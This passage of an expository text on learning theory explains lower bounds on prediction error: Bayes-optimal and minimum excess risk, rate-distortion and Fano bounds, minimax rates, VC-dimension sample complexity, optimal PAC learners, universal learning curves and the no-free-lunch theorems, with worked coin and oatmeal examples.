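With no flips the error is 0.25. After ten flips it is 0.181, of which 1/72, or 0.0139, comes from not knowing the coin's bias. For a learner who predicts the raw frequency k/n, that part is 1/60, or 0.0167. The table gives this extra loss for three procedures after ten flips.

| Procedure | Bias 0.5 | Bias 0.7 | Bias 0.95 | Average over all biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
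| Posterior mean | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0089 | 0.0139 |
| Raw frequency | 0.0250 | 0.0210 | 0.0048 | 0.0167 |
| Always answer 0.7 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1233 |

Only the last column has a lower bound above zero. Always answering 0.7 gives no extra loss on a coin with bias 0.7, but its average extra loss is high. The raw frequency is a sensible procedure, and its extra loss is below 1/72 on the third of coins with a bias under 1/6 or over 5/6, and above 1/72 on the rest.

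### Splitting the error into two parts

Xu and Raginsky split the Bayes-optimal error, for any loss, into the part that would remain if the parameters were known and the part that comes from not knowing them:

Bayes-optimal error = lowest error with the parameters known + minimum excess risk

For ten flips, this becomes 0.181 = 0.167 + 0.014. They equate the first term with aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the parameters are known, and the second with the smallest possible epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

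Learning theorists also split a trained model's excess error, but by cause, into approximation error (the family of predictors is too narrow), estimation error (there are too few data) and optimisation error (training is incomplete). *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) recommends these terms to researchers on uncertainty. The sum of the three errors, averaged over the prior, can't be smaller than the minimum excess risk.

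The minimum excess risk is never negative, and it never rises as the number of examples n grows. Both facts follow from Xu and Raginsky's data processing lemma in the opening section, since the error with known parameters doesn't depend on n.

This holds on average, but a particular example can leave the optimal learner less certain. After ten heads in a row, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is 0.0059. If the next flip is tails, the variance rises to 0.0093, but tails is unlikely at that point, and the average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.0054.

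The lemma doesn't imply that the excess shrinks to zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with a hidden fair bit and two possible inputs. At input 0 the label is a fair coin flip independent of the hidden bit, and at input 1 the label is the hidden bit. If every training example has input 0 and the learner must predict the label at input 1, the excess under log loss is still one bit after a million examples. A single example at input 1 reduces the excess to zero.

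In the usual setting, the new input comes from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a learner who will face input 1 also sees it in training. But Young shows that if input 1 makes up only a small share η of the data, the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before the excess falls much. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes more generally that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which experiments are available.

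Young also shows that new data can enlarge the epistemic part. For example, suppose J and Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports whether they are equal. Before the report, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so the uncertainty about Y is all aleatoric. After it, knowing J would determine Y, so the uncertainty is all epistemic. The total uncertainty is one bit both times, so this doesn't contradict the lemma. Xu and Raginsky's excess can't grow this way, because they assume the examples are independent given the parameters.

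### Information as the price of learning

Under log loss, the minimum excess risk has an exact value in terms of information. Suppose the examples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The best expected loss on example i is the entropy of its label given its input and the earlier examples. With W known, it is the entropy given the input and W. The excess is the difference:

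excess on example i = I(W; Yᵢ given Xᵢ and the earlier examples)

By the chain rule for mutual information, the information in a whole sequence is the information in the first item, plus what the second adds to the first, and so on. If the inputs themselves tell nothing about W, adding up the excesses therefore gives

total excess over n examples = I(W; the n examples)

Jeon and Van Roy describe this as a trade in which the optimal learner incurs one nat of excess loss for each nat of information it gains about the target. For the coin, the learner starts by giving heads a probability of one half, so its loss on the first flip is 0.693 nats. Someone who knows the bias has an average loss of 0.5 nats, so the learner's excess on that flip is 0.193 nats. The total excess is 0.85 nats after ten flips and 1.90 after a hundred.

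If the prior covers only finitely many targets, the total excess loss can never exceed the prior's entropy. For example, a learner who must identify one of 1,024 equally likely rules incurs at most ten bits of excess loss in total, however long the sequence.

When a target has continuous parameters, the excess loss can persist however many examples there are, but it shrinks as they accumulate. Roughly, n examples determine each parameter to within a distance proportional to 1/√n, which takes about ½ ln n nats of information. The total excess for a smooth family with d parameters therefore grows like (d/2) ln n, and the excess on the next example is about d/(2n). For the coin, d is 1, so d/(2n) gives 0.05 after ten flips and 0.005 after a hundred. The exact values are 0.0385 and 0.0048. Xu and Raginsky prove this rate for fixed d as n grows, so it does not describe a network with more weights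 than examples.

The result also extends to other losses. For zero-one loss, the minimum excess risk is at most the square root of half the information that the next label would give about the parameters, so it is at most of order √(d/n). For squared loss with labels between −b and b, it is at most 2b² times that information. These upper bounds show that the best procedure does at least this well. Proving that every procedure must have some excess risk requires a lower bound.

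### Turning missing information into a floor

The minimum excess risk can reach zero while information about the target is still missing, so it has no general lower bound proportional to that information or to its square root. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the target is made of two numbers. The loss depends only on the first, which one example reveals exactly. After that the excess risk is zero, but later examples still supply information about the second.

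Their solution comes from Shannon's theory of lossy compression. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest amount of information about W that a description needs if the predictions made from it are to have an average excess of at most D. A procedure sees W only through the data, so by the data processing inequality its output carries at most I(W; data) about W. An excess of D is therefore possible only if

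R(D) ≤ I(W; data)

The largest D for which a learner would need more information than the data contain is a floor for every procedure.

For the coin, the excess under squared loss is the mean squared error in estimating the bias. By an inequality of Shannon's, describing a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with mean squared error D takes at least ½ ln(1/(2πeD)) nats. Ten flips give 0.85 nats of information about the bias, so D is at least 0.0106. The table compares this lower limit with the exact excess and with Xu and Raginsky's upper limit. For the upper limit, heads is coded as ½ and tails as −½, which leaves the squared errors unchanged.

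| Flips seen | Information about the bias (nats) | Floor from rate-distortion | Exact minimum excess | Upper limit from information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.0106 | 0.0139 | 0.0193 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |

Such limits are useful when the posterior is too complicated to write down. They aren't needed for a coin, where the exact answer takes one line. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a lower limit of order p/n for a family with p parameters, which matches the order of the upper limit for squared loss with bounded labels. Their proof needs a smooth family, a convex set of possible predictors and a loss that is sensitive to every parameter. Linear regression meets these conditions. They explain that a general neural network is harder because it may have many more weights than examples, and because swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights but not the function.

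Jeon and Van Roy use a similar function to bound the average excess over a sequence of T examples above and below. Under log loss, the average excess lies between ε and 2ε, where ε is the tolerance at which describing the target takes exactly εT nats.

Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, apply the method to classification without label noise. In one example, the numbers to be classified and an unknown boundary are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a number's label is 1 when it lies above the boundary. They show that reaching an error of D takes at least ln(1/(2eD)) nats of information about the boundary. Ten labelled numbers give 2.02 nats on average, so the error is at least 2.4%. The best rule puts the boundary halfway between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, and its average error is 1/24,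 or 4.2%.

For richer classes, Nokleby and Beirami find a lower bound of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). The result assumes that d equals the number of parameters and that small changes in the parameters change the predictions.

Their general bounds cover fewer procedures than the others in this section, because they apply only to procedures that choose one set of parameters and predict with it. After one head from the workshop with two kinds of coin, such a procedure must predict 0.9 or 0.1. The better choice, 0.9, has an excess of 0.064 under squared loss, while the posterior mean, 0.82, has an excess of 0.058. A lower bound for such procedures may therefore be too high for procedures in general. This makes no difference in the boundary example, because the best rule overall picks a single boundary.

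### If the prior is wrong

The most common objection to Bayesian methods is that nobody knows the true prior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* similarly points out that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the model of the data are well specified. The objection covers two different mistakes, since both the learner and the theorist can assume the wrong prior.

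A wrong prior doesn't change the Bayes-optimal error, but it raises the learner's error above it, sometimes only slightly. Suppose that coins' biases are spread evenly between ½ and 1, but the learner assumes they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true prior makes up half of the learner's prior, so the learner gives any sequence of flips at least half the probability that a learner with the true prior would give it. The extra log loss is then at most one bit in total, over any number of flips. Jeon and Van Roy prove more generally that the total extra loss from a wrong prior is at most the KL divergence from the true prior to the assumed one.

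That divergence is infinite if the learner has ruled out targets that occur, and the excess loss may then never disappear. A learner that is certain every coin has a bias of 0.1 or 0.9 will eventually settle on 0.9 for a coin with bias 0.6, and its excess squared loss will stay at 0.09. Always predicting 0.5 would give an excess loss of only 0.01.

Jeon and Van Roy study the same failure in linear regression, where the learner ignores one of the relevant features. Their bound on the learner's average log loss contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. With ten relevant features and a noise variance of 0.01, the term is 5 nats. It falls to 1.2 nats if the learner also assumes more noise than there is, to allow for anything it left out.

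The theorist's mistake is more serious for a floor. If the theorist calculates the floor for one prior and the targets come from another, the error of a real procedure may be above or below that floor. Xu proved that when the loss lies between 0 and 1, the lowest achievable expected loss changes by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Treating a whole procedure as a single action extends this result to learning from data. If two priors never differ by more than 0.02 in the probability of any set of targets, their floors differ by at most 0.02. That difference is small compared with an error rate of 20%, but larger than the whole excess for the coin, which is 0.014.

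### If the learner knows more than its n examples

Suppose a pretrained network sees ten flips of each of many coins from the workshop and has an average excess of 0.002, far below 1/72. The proof assumed that the learner's output depended on the coin only through the ten flips, and pretraining can break that assumption in two ways.

The network's training data may have included earlier flips of the same coins. With 90 earlier flips per coin, the learner has 100 flips of each, and the minimum excess is 1/612, or about 0.0016. Alternatively, the network may have seen only other coins and learnt from them that the workshop makes only coins of bias 0.1 and 0.9. In that case the uniform prior was wrong, and the minimum excess after ten flips under the correct prior is about 0.0003.

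As in the opening section, the floor has to take this earlier evidence into account too. A well-chosen architecture raises the same issue to a lesser degree. If the prior already reflects everything known about the targets, a network built to suit typical targets has no further advantage over the posterior mean.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity between excess loss and information to study models that learn from examples in their input. By the chain rule, the information such a model gathers splits into information about what all its tasks share and information about what is particular to each one. The excess loss from learning the shared part becomes negligible when averaged over many tasks, but each new task still adds excess loss while the model learns its particulars.

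The reply keeps the theorem true but makes it less useful, because nobody knows how much information the weights of a model trained on much of the internet already contain about a given target. If such a model reaches a very low error from ten examples, it may use examples well or it may have hardly needed them, and we can't determine which from a lower bound on error calculated from the ten examples alone.

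### If the average is not what matters

An average over targets is useful to someone who will face many problems from the same source, such as a bank that scores a million loans. It matters less to someone estimating the bias of one coin, whose error may be well below or well above the Bayes-optimal average. A doctor might accept a worse average error in return for a guarantee on the rarest disease.

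Even if the prior is wrong, the Bayes-optimal error limits the worst-case guarantee any algorithm can have, because an algorithm's worst-case error is at least as large as its average error under the prior. A theorist can therefore choose whichever prior gives the highest lower bound.

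## Worst-case limits over a class of problems

A Bayes-optimal error holds for one prior, and somebody has to choose that prior. The minimax risk needs only a class of possible targets. It is the lowest error that a procedure can guarantee, whichever target in the class is the real one:

minimax risk = minimum over procedures of [maximum over targets of (average loss)]

The average runs over data sets of n examples.

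As the previous section explained, the Bayes-optimal error under any prior on the class is a lower bound on the minimax risk. Statisticians call the prior with the highest Bayes-optimal error the least favourable prior. In many problems, its Bayes-optimal error equals the minimax risk.

### A guarantee for every coin

For the coin of unknown bias, with squared loss on the next flip, the minimax risk is 0.25 however many flips the learner sees. No procedure can average less than 0.25 on a fair coin, and one that ignores the data and always answers 0.5 averages exactly 0.25 on every coin. The fair coin is the worst case because its flips are the most random, which has nothing to do with learning. Theorists therefore usually subtract the expected loss of a predictor that knows the target, and study the minimax excess.

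Lecture notes from Duke University look for the minimax rule among priors that act like extra flips. A prior of this kind adds a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails to the record, so the posterior mean after k heads is (k + a)/(n + a + b). Laplace's rule is the case a = b = 1. On a coin of bias w, such a rule has an expected excess of

[n·w(1 − w) + (a − w(a + b))²] / (n + a + b)²

If a and b both equal √n/2, the numerator is n/4 for every w, and the excess is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) on every coin. No procedure can have a lower maximum, because its average under this prior would then also be lower, and the posterior mean already has the lowest average. For ten flips the minimax excess is 0.0144.

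The same rule is a weighted average of the raw frequency and ½, as shown in notes from Simon Fraser University. With ten flips the weights are 0.76 and 0.24, so seven heads give an estimate of 0.652.

| Rule after ten flips | Excess on the worst coin | Average excess, all biases equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.0174 | 0.0139 |
| Minimax rule | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Raw frequency | 0.0250 | 0.0167 |

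The worst-case guarantee sacrifices little accuracy here, but it can be a poor tradeoff with more data. After 1,000 flips, the minimax rule is more accurate than the raw frequency only for coins with a bias between about 0.38 and 0.62.

### From learning to naming the target

For most classes nobody can find the least favourable prior, so proofs use one that is hard enough to give a useful lower bound. Scarlett and Cevher describe the standard method, which picks a finite set of hard targets and treats learning as identifying the correct one.

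Suppose there are 360 equally likely inputs, and the class contains 2^100 rules for labelling them yes or no. Any two rules disagree on at least 72 inputs, or 20%. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a theorem from coding theory, guarantees that such a class exists. Someone picks a rule at random, and the learner sees 100 labels, each flipped with probability 0.1.

If the learner's predictor disagrees with the true rule on fewer than 36 inputs, it is closer to the true rule than to any other. Anyone with the predictor could then identify the true rule by finding the nearest one. A proof that nobody can identify the rule reliably therefore also proves that no learner can reliably get fewer than 36 inputs wrong.

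The labels limit how well any learner can identify the rule. A yes-or-no label that is wrong one time in ten carries at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so 100 labels carry at most 53.1 bits about the rule, even if the learner chooses each input after seeing the earlier labels. Identifying one of 2^100 rules takes 100 bits, so 100 labels are too few to do it reliably.

Fano's inequality turns the shortfall into a probability of error. Imagine telling the true rule to someone who already knows the learner's guess. One bit is enough to say whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability p, at most 100 more bits say which rule is the true one. The uncertainty left after the guess is therefore at most 1 + 100p bits. It is also at least 100 − 53.1 bits, because the guess can't contain more information than the labels. In general, for M equally likely targets,

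probability of naming the wrong target ≥ 1 − (information in the data + 1 bit) / log₂ M

In the example, this bound is 1 − 54.1/100, or about 0.46. With at least that probability, the predictor disagrees with the true rule on 10% of inputs or more, so the average disagreement is at least about 4.6%. On each input where they disagree, the chance of mispredicting a noisy label is 0.8 higher, so the minimax excess is at least about 0.037.

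Choosing the hard set of targets is the creative part of the proof. Scarlett and Cevher explain that the targets must be numerous and hard to distinguish, yet far enough apart that identifying the wrong one implies a large loss. Some proofs construct the set explicitly, while others only show that it exists or pack in as many targets as will fit.

Fano's inequality can be very loose for a given number of examples, as Scarlett and Cevher also point out. Counting gives a much stronger bound here. A procedure names one rule for each of the 2^100 possible strings of labels, and no string has a probability above 0.9^100 under any rule. The chance of naming the right rule is therefore at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the probability of error is almost 1. Fano's inequality shows only that it is at least 0.46. However, counting gives no bound beyond 117 labels, while Fano's inequality still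 gives one at 186. Fano's inequality is also easier to apply, since it needs only an upper limit on the information.

### When two targets are enough

Some problems are hard even when only two targets are possible. Lucien Le Cam's two-point method picks two targets and uses the best possible test between them. If the data have distribution P₀ under one target and P₁ under the other, and the two are equally likely, then

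error rate of the best test = ½ (1 − total variation distance between P₀ and P₁)

*On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives this floor as a special case of a more general limit on the Bayes-optimal error.

For the coin, the two biases can be 0.3 and 0.7. An estimate closer to the wrong one is off by at least 0.2, so its squared error is at least 0.04. After ten flips, the best test goes with the majority, breaks ties at random, and picks the wrong bias 9.9% of the time. Every procedure therefore has an average squared error of at least 0.04 × 0.099, or about 0.004, on one of the two coins. This lower bound is less than a third of the exact value, 0.0144, but it can be made to shrink at the same rate, 1/n, by choosing biases whose gap is proportional to 1/√n.

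Comparing two targets is enough when the difficulty comes from a single uncertain number, but it can give a very weak lower bound when the difficulty comes from the number of possible targets. In the example with 2^100 rules, a test between any two given rules fails less than 0.02% of the time after 100 labels, so the two-point lower bound is close to zero. The method may also capture only part of an error. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) uses it for the part that comes from random variation in the sample, and compares two mixtures of targets to bound the rest.

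Assouad's method combines many two-point tests. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) describes it as turning one estimation problem into several yes-or-no tests whose errors add up. The most widely known lower bound in learning theory also combines many yes-or-no questions.

### How many examples a class requires

The lower bound applies to a class of classifiers and depends on the class's VC dimension d. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have d = 3, because they can split some sets of three points in every possible way but no set of four. Upright rectangles have d = 4. The labels are noise-free and always match one classifier in the class, called the target. For every distribution of inputs and every target in the class, a training algorithm must reach a population error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Leslie Valiant introduced this requirement,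 later called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984.

In 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every procedure needs at least

(d − 1) / (32ε) examples

The proof takes d points that the class can label in every way. One heavy point gets probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 light points share the remaining 8ε equally. Fair coin tosses decide the labels of the light points. Most examples land on the heavy point and give no information about the light points' labels, and the label of one light point gives no information about another's.

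For d = 101 and ε = 0.05, the heavy point has probability 0.6, and each of the 100 light points has probability 0.004. Of 62 examples, about 25 land on light points, and almost never more than 50, so at least 50 light points almost always go unseen. Every procedure then mislabels half of the unseen points on average, which gives an average error of at least 25 × 0.004 = 0.10. If the procedure labels the heavy point correctly, its error can't exceed 0.4, so the average can reach 0.10 only if the error is above 0.05 at least one time in seven. That is far more often than the permitted 1%, so a procedure needs at least 63 examples.

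Ehrenfeucht and colleagues stress that the theorem holds for algorithms with infinite computing resources. It also covers algorithms whose predictor lies outside the class. Ehrenfeucht's team did not seriously try to find the best constant. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) replaces 32 with 12 for δ up to 1/20, which raises the bound from 63 examples to 167. If only the average error must be at most ε, a variant of the proof gives a bound of (d − 1)/(2 × 2.718 × ε), or 368 examples.

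Higher confidence also requires more examples. Anselm Blumer and colleagues had shown earlier that a learner needs at least (1 − ε)/ε × ln(1/δ) examples, because a small sample can miss an important region of inputs. That is 88 examples for 5% error with 99% confidence, even if d is tiny. Together, these results show that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

When noise leaves even the best classifier in the class with an error L above zero, Devroye and Lugosi show that the excess over L is at least of order √(L(d − 1)/n) on some distribution. Halving this excess takes four times as many examples, whereas halving the error without noise takes only twice as many.

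### Procedures that match the floor

A lower bound on the number of examples might be smaller than any procedure can achieve. The simplest procedure that might match this one is empirical risk minimisation, which outputs any classifier in the class that fits all the examples. Its classical guarantee requires on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which exceeds the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) explains that this factor is unavoidable for proper procedures, which must output a member of the class. Whether other procedures could avoid it remained open for decades.

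Building on work by Hans Simon, Hanneke (2015) showed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* that a majority vote can learn from a number of examples that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The procedure trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and predicts the label that most of them choose. Each classifier may be wrong somewhere, but one that fits fresh examples from the region where another fails will rarely fail in the same place.

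Later work simplified the vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a method from 1996 that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data, is also optimal. According to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), Hanneke's procedure uses 729 voters for 4,096 examples, while the number of voters in bagging grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy showed in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that three voters are enough. Their learner splits the data into three equal blocks, fits a classifier to each and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and the proof shows that these overlaps are small.

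"Optimal" here refers to how the number of examples grows, and the constants are still far apart. The theorem of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy has a constant of ten million, so it requires about 21 billion examples for d = 101, ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence. The classical guarantee, in the form they use in their proof, requires about 90,000 despite its extra logarithm. The numbers are much closer for average error. In 1994 David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth gave a rule, the one-inclusion graph predictor, with average error at most d/(n + 1).

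| Requirement for d = 101 | Every procedure needs at least | Known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of at most 5% | 368 examples | 2,019 examples |
| Error of at most 5%, with 99% confidence | 167 examples | about 90,000 examples |

With noisy labels, plain empirical risk minimisation is optimal without a vote. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) describes how sharper tools from probability theory established this by removing the logarithm from its guarantee.

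Similar results now exist for problems with more than two labels, with the DS dimension replacing the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies these results to models that produce an answer step by step. The number of examples the best procedure needs doesn't depend on the length of the chain, but a procedure that picks at random among the models that fit the data can need more examples for longer chains.

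A lower bound that covers only some procedures, such as the one for proper procedures, is not an error floor in the sense used here. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) derives even narrower lower bounds that apply to a single fixed learning algorithm, so another algorithm may beat them.

### When the distribution stays the same as data accumulate

The probability of the light points in the proof depends on ε. Keeping the lower bound on the error high for a larger n requires making these points rarer, so the hard distribution changes with the number of examples. In practice, a learner collects more data from the same distribution. The next table compares the two situations for 100 light points whose labels are coin tosses. One column keeps the probability of each light point at 0.004, and the other uses the worst value for each n.

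| Examples | Best average error, light points fixed at 0.004 | Best average error, worst light points for this n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.183 |
| 250 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0184 |
| 2,000 | 0.00007 | 0.0092 |

On the fixed distribution, the error falls exponentially in n because the learner eventually sees every light point. The worst-case error falls only as 1/n. Both rates are correct because the minimax lower bound guarantees a bad distribution for each n and each procedure, but that distribution can change with n.

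Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, reversed the order by fixing the distribution before letting n grow. They asked how fast the best procedure's error must fall if the procedure has to work for every distribution. The type of curve must be the same for every distribution, though its constants may differ. For noise-free labels and any class with at least three classifiers, they proved there are only three types.

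| Learning curve | Example of a class |
|---|---|
| Exponential, like e^(−n) | Any finite class, or cutoffs at whole numbers |
| Like 1/n | Cutoffs anywhere on the number line |
| Arbitrarily slow | All classifiers on the number line |

The finite case is easy to prove. There are finitely many wrong classifiers, so one of them has the smallest error, say 0.01. Each wrong classifier fits all n examples with probability at most 0.99^n, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most 0.99^n times the size of the class. A learner that outputs any classifier that fits the data therefore outputs a wrong one with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n.

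"Arbitrarily slow" means that for any procedure and any rate of decline, however slow, some fixed distribution keeps the error above that rate for infinitely many n. The error still goes to zero, but no rate is guaranteed.

The type of curve depends on a game between a learner and an opponent. In each round, the opponent names a point, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. At least one classifier in the class must always agree with every declared label. If the opponent has no plan for playing forever, the curve is exponential. The opponent has no such plan when the classifiers are whole-number cutoffs, because a plan must allow for both labels at every point, and once a number is declared above the cutoff, only finitely many cutoffs remain. If cutoffs can fall anywhere on the number line, there is always another possible cutoff between the remaining limits,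 so the opponent can play forever. The curve becomes arbitrarily slow if the opponent can also play forever while naming one more point in each round than in the last and declaring any pattern of labels on the whole group.

These types have little to do with the VC dimension. Suppose the inputs are split into separate groups of one point, two points, three points and so on, and each classifier labels some selection of points from a single group "yes" and everything else "no". The VC dimension is infinite, so no number of examples guarantees a low error on every distribution. Yet the error falls exponentially on each fixed distribution, because one example labeled "yes" identifies the group and leaves only finitely many possible classifiers.

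The best procedures differ too. Bousquet and colleagues found classes that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some versions of empirical risk minimisation learn arbitrarily slowly. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) finds that with noisy labels, the excess error falls in one of four ways: exponentially, slightly slower than exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly.

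### The complaint that worst cases are rare

Bousquet and colleagues report a common criticism of the PAC model, that "real-world data is rarely worst-case". They cite experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro in the early 1990s, in which errors fell much faster than the theory suggested. They also note that practitioners plot a learning curve for one source of data, while the minimax risk is the highest point over all possible curves at each sample size. Real distributions, such as those of emails, aren't chosen to contain exactly the rare cases that a sample of a given size will miss.

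The criticism is right that a minimax lower bound does not predict the error on a particular problem. A learner can have a smaller error on that problem without contradicting the theorem. If the targets that occur in practice share some structure, the remedy is to study a smaller class with that structure, whose minimax risk may be much lower.

For some classes, the slow rate persists even when the distribution stays fixed as the sample size n grows. András Antos and Gábor Lugosi showed in 1998 that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d in which every learning procedure has an error of at least about d/(2n), for infinitely many n, under some fixed distribution that depends on the procedure. For these classes, fixing the distribution improves only the constant.

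An exponential curve is also hard to use in advance, because its constants depend on the unknown distribution. A learner with 1,000 examples doesn't know whether the rare inputs have a probability of 0.004 or 0.001, so it can't tell from the theory whether to expect an error of 0.4% or 1.8%. Once it has a predictor, it can estimate the error on fresh test examples. The minimax risk is useful before then, for example when a hospital must decide how many scans to label and wants a guarantee that holds whatever the patients are like.

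## No-free-lunch theorems, when nothing is assumed

Every limit so far assumes something about the target, whether a known distribution, a prior or a class. The no-free-lunch theorems allow every possible way of labelling the inputs. David Wolpert published the best-known version for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in 1996. Many people have taken it to show that no learning algorithm is better justified than any other. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but that conclusion may not follow from it.

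### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A target labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible targets. The learner has tried six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty.

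Suppose all six were N. Four targets fit these data, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. The table gives the share of the two predictions that are wrong.

| Prediction | Truth NN | Truth NT | Truth TN | Truth TT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| NT | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TN | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TT | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

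Whatever a procedure does with the six labels, it ends up in one of these rows or a random mixture of them, so its average error is 0.5. The same is true for any other six labels. Wolpert's theorem states the general result, for two labels and zero-one loss:

average over all targets of (expected error on inputs outside the training set) = 1/2

The result holds for every procedure, every distribution of inputs and every sample smaller than the domain. It also holds for noisy labels if each input's probability of being T is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

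Giving every target equal weight amounts to assuming a uniform prior, under which the Bayes-optimal error on unseen inputs is 1/2. Picking one of the 256 targets at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each kind of oatmeal, so the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by counting. With k possible labels, exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data assign any particular label to an unseen input, so the posterior there stays uniform. Every procedure therefore reaches the Bayes-optimal error, whereas usually only a good one does.

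The result depends on how we measure error. If all eight kinds are equally common and we also count errors on the six familiar ones, a procedure that reproduces the familiar labels has an average error of 1/8, and one that reverses them has 7/8. Under squared loss, with T coded as 1 and N as 0, always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 on the untried kinds, while answering 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 0.5.

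### One bad target for every procedure

The version in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's 2014 textbook counts error on all inputs, including those in the training set, and doesn't average over targets. For any procedure given fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a noise-free target on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof works like the one for the VC lower bound, with 2n equally likely inputs, coin-toss labels and no heavy point. The training sample misses at least n inputs, so for some target the average error is at least 1/4. If the error on that target is at least 1/8 with probability p, the average is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7.

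With four random examples of the eight kinds of oatmeal, the average error over all targets is exactly 0.293. A procedure that remembers the kinds it has tried and tosses a coin for the rest has this expected error on every target, so 0.293 is also the minimax risk. With K equally likely inputs and n examples, the value is ½(1 − 1/K)^n, which is 0.4995 for a thousand examples and a million inputs. For any procedure and any sample size, a large enough K therefore gives a problem on which the procedure hardly beats guessing.

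The proof of the textbook no-free-lunch theorem needs inputs that are spread out widely. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that the theorem no longer holds as stated if we know that the distribution has a small Rényi entropy, a measure of spread related to Shannon entropy. If most inputs are of a few kinds, a learner can memorise those kinds.

In these proofs the hard problem may change with the sample size, but Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that a single distribution can be hard at every sample size. Given any sequence of error rates that starts at 1/16 or less and falls to zero, however slowly, for every procedure there is a noise-free distribution on which its expected error is at least the given rate at every sample size. Devroye's construction spreads probability over infinitely many inputs and puts enough on the rare ones that a sample of any size misses a large enough share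 to keep the expected error that high.

Some procedures, including versions of nearest-neighbour voting, approach the Bayes error on every distribution. Devroye's theorem shows that none of them has a guaranteed rate of convergence that holds for every distribution. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) cites the theorem as the reason that useful results on rates need assumptions about the distribution. The slow-rate result of Bousquet and colleagues is a little weaker than Devroye's, because it holds for infinitely many sample sizes but not all.

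### From the theorem to scepticism

Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and picks the one with the lowest error on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation does the same but picks the one with the highest error. Both turn data into a predictor, so by Wolpert's theorem both have an average error of 1/2 on unseen inputs. In the 1990s Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average", and that cross-validation had no better formal justification than anti-cross-validation.

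Besides the theorem, the argument needs three premises, all open to objection: that weighting all targets equally is neutral, that only inputs outside the training set count toward the error, and that a learning algorithm takes only data as input.

### Is equal weight neutral?

In 1995 R. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected that a uniform distribution over targets describes a random universe, where learning is impossible by definition, so it's no surprise that all methods are equally good there. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that anyone who holds this prior is very opinionated. Someone who gives equal weight to all infinite sequences of T and N is certain in advance that half the outcomes will be T in the long run, and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

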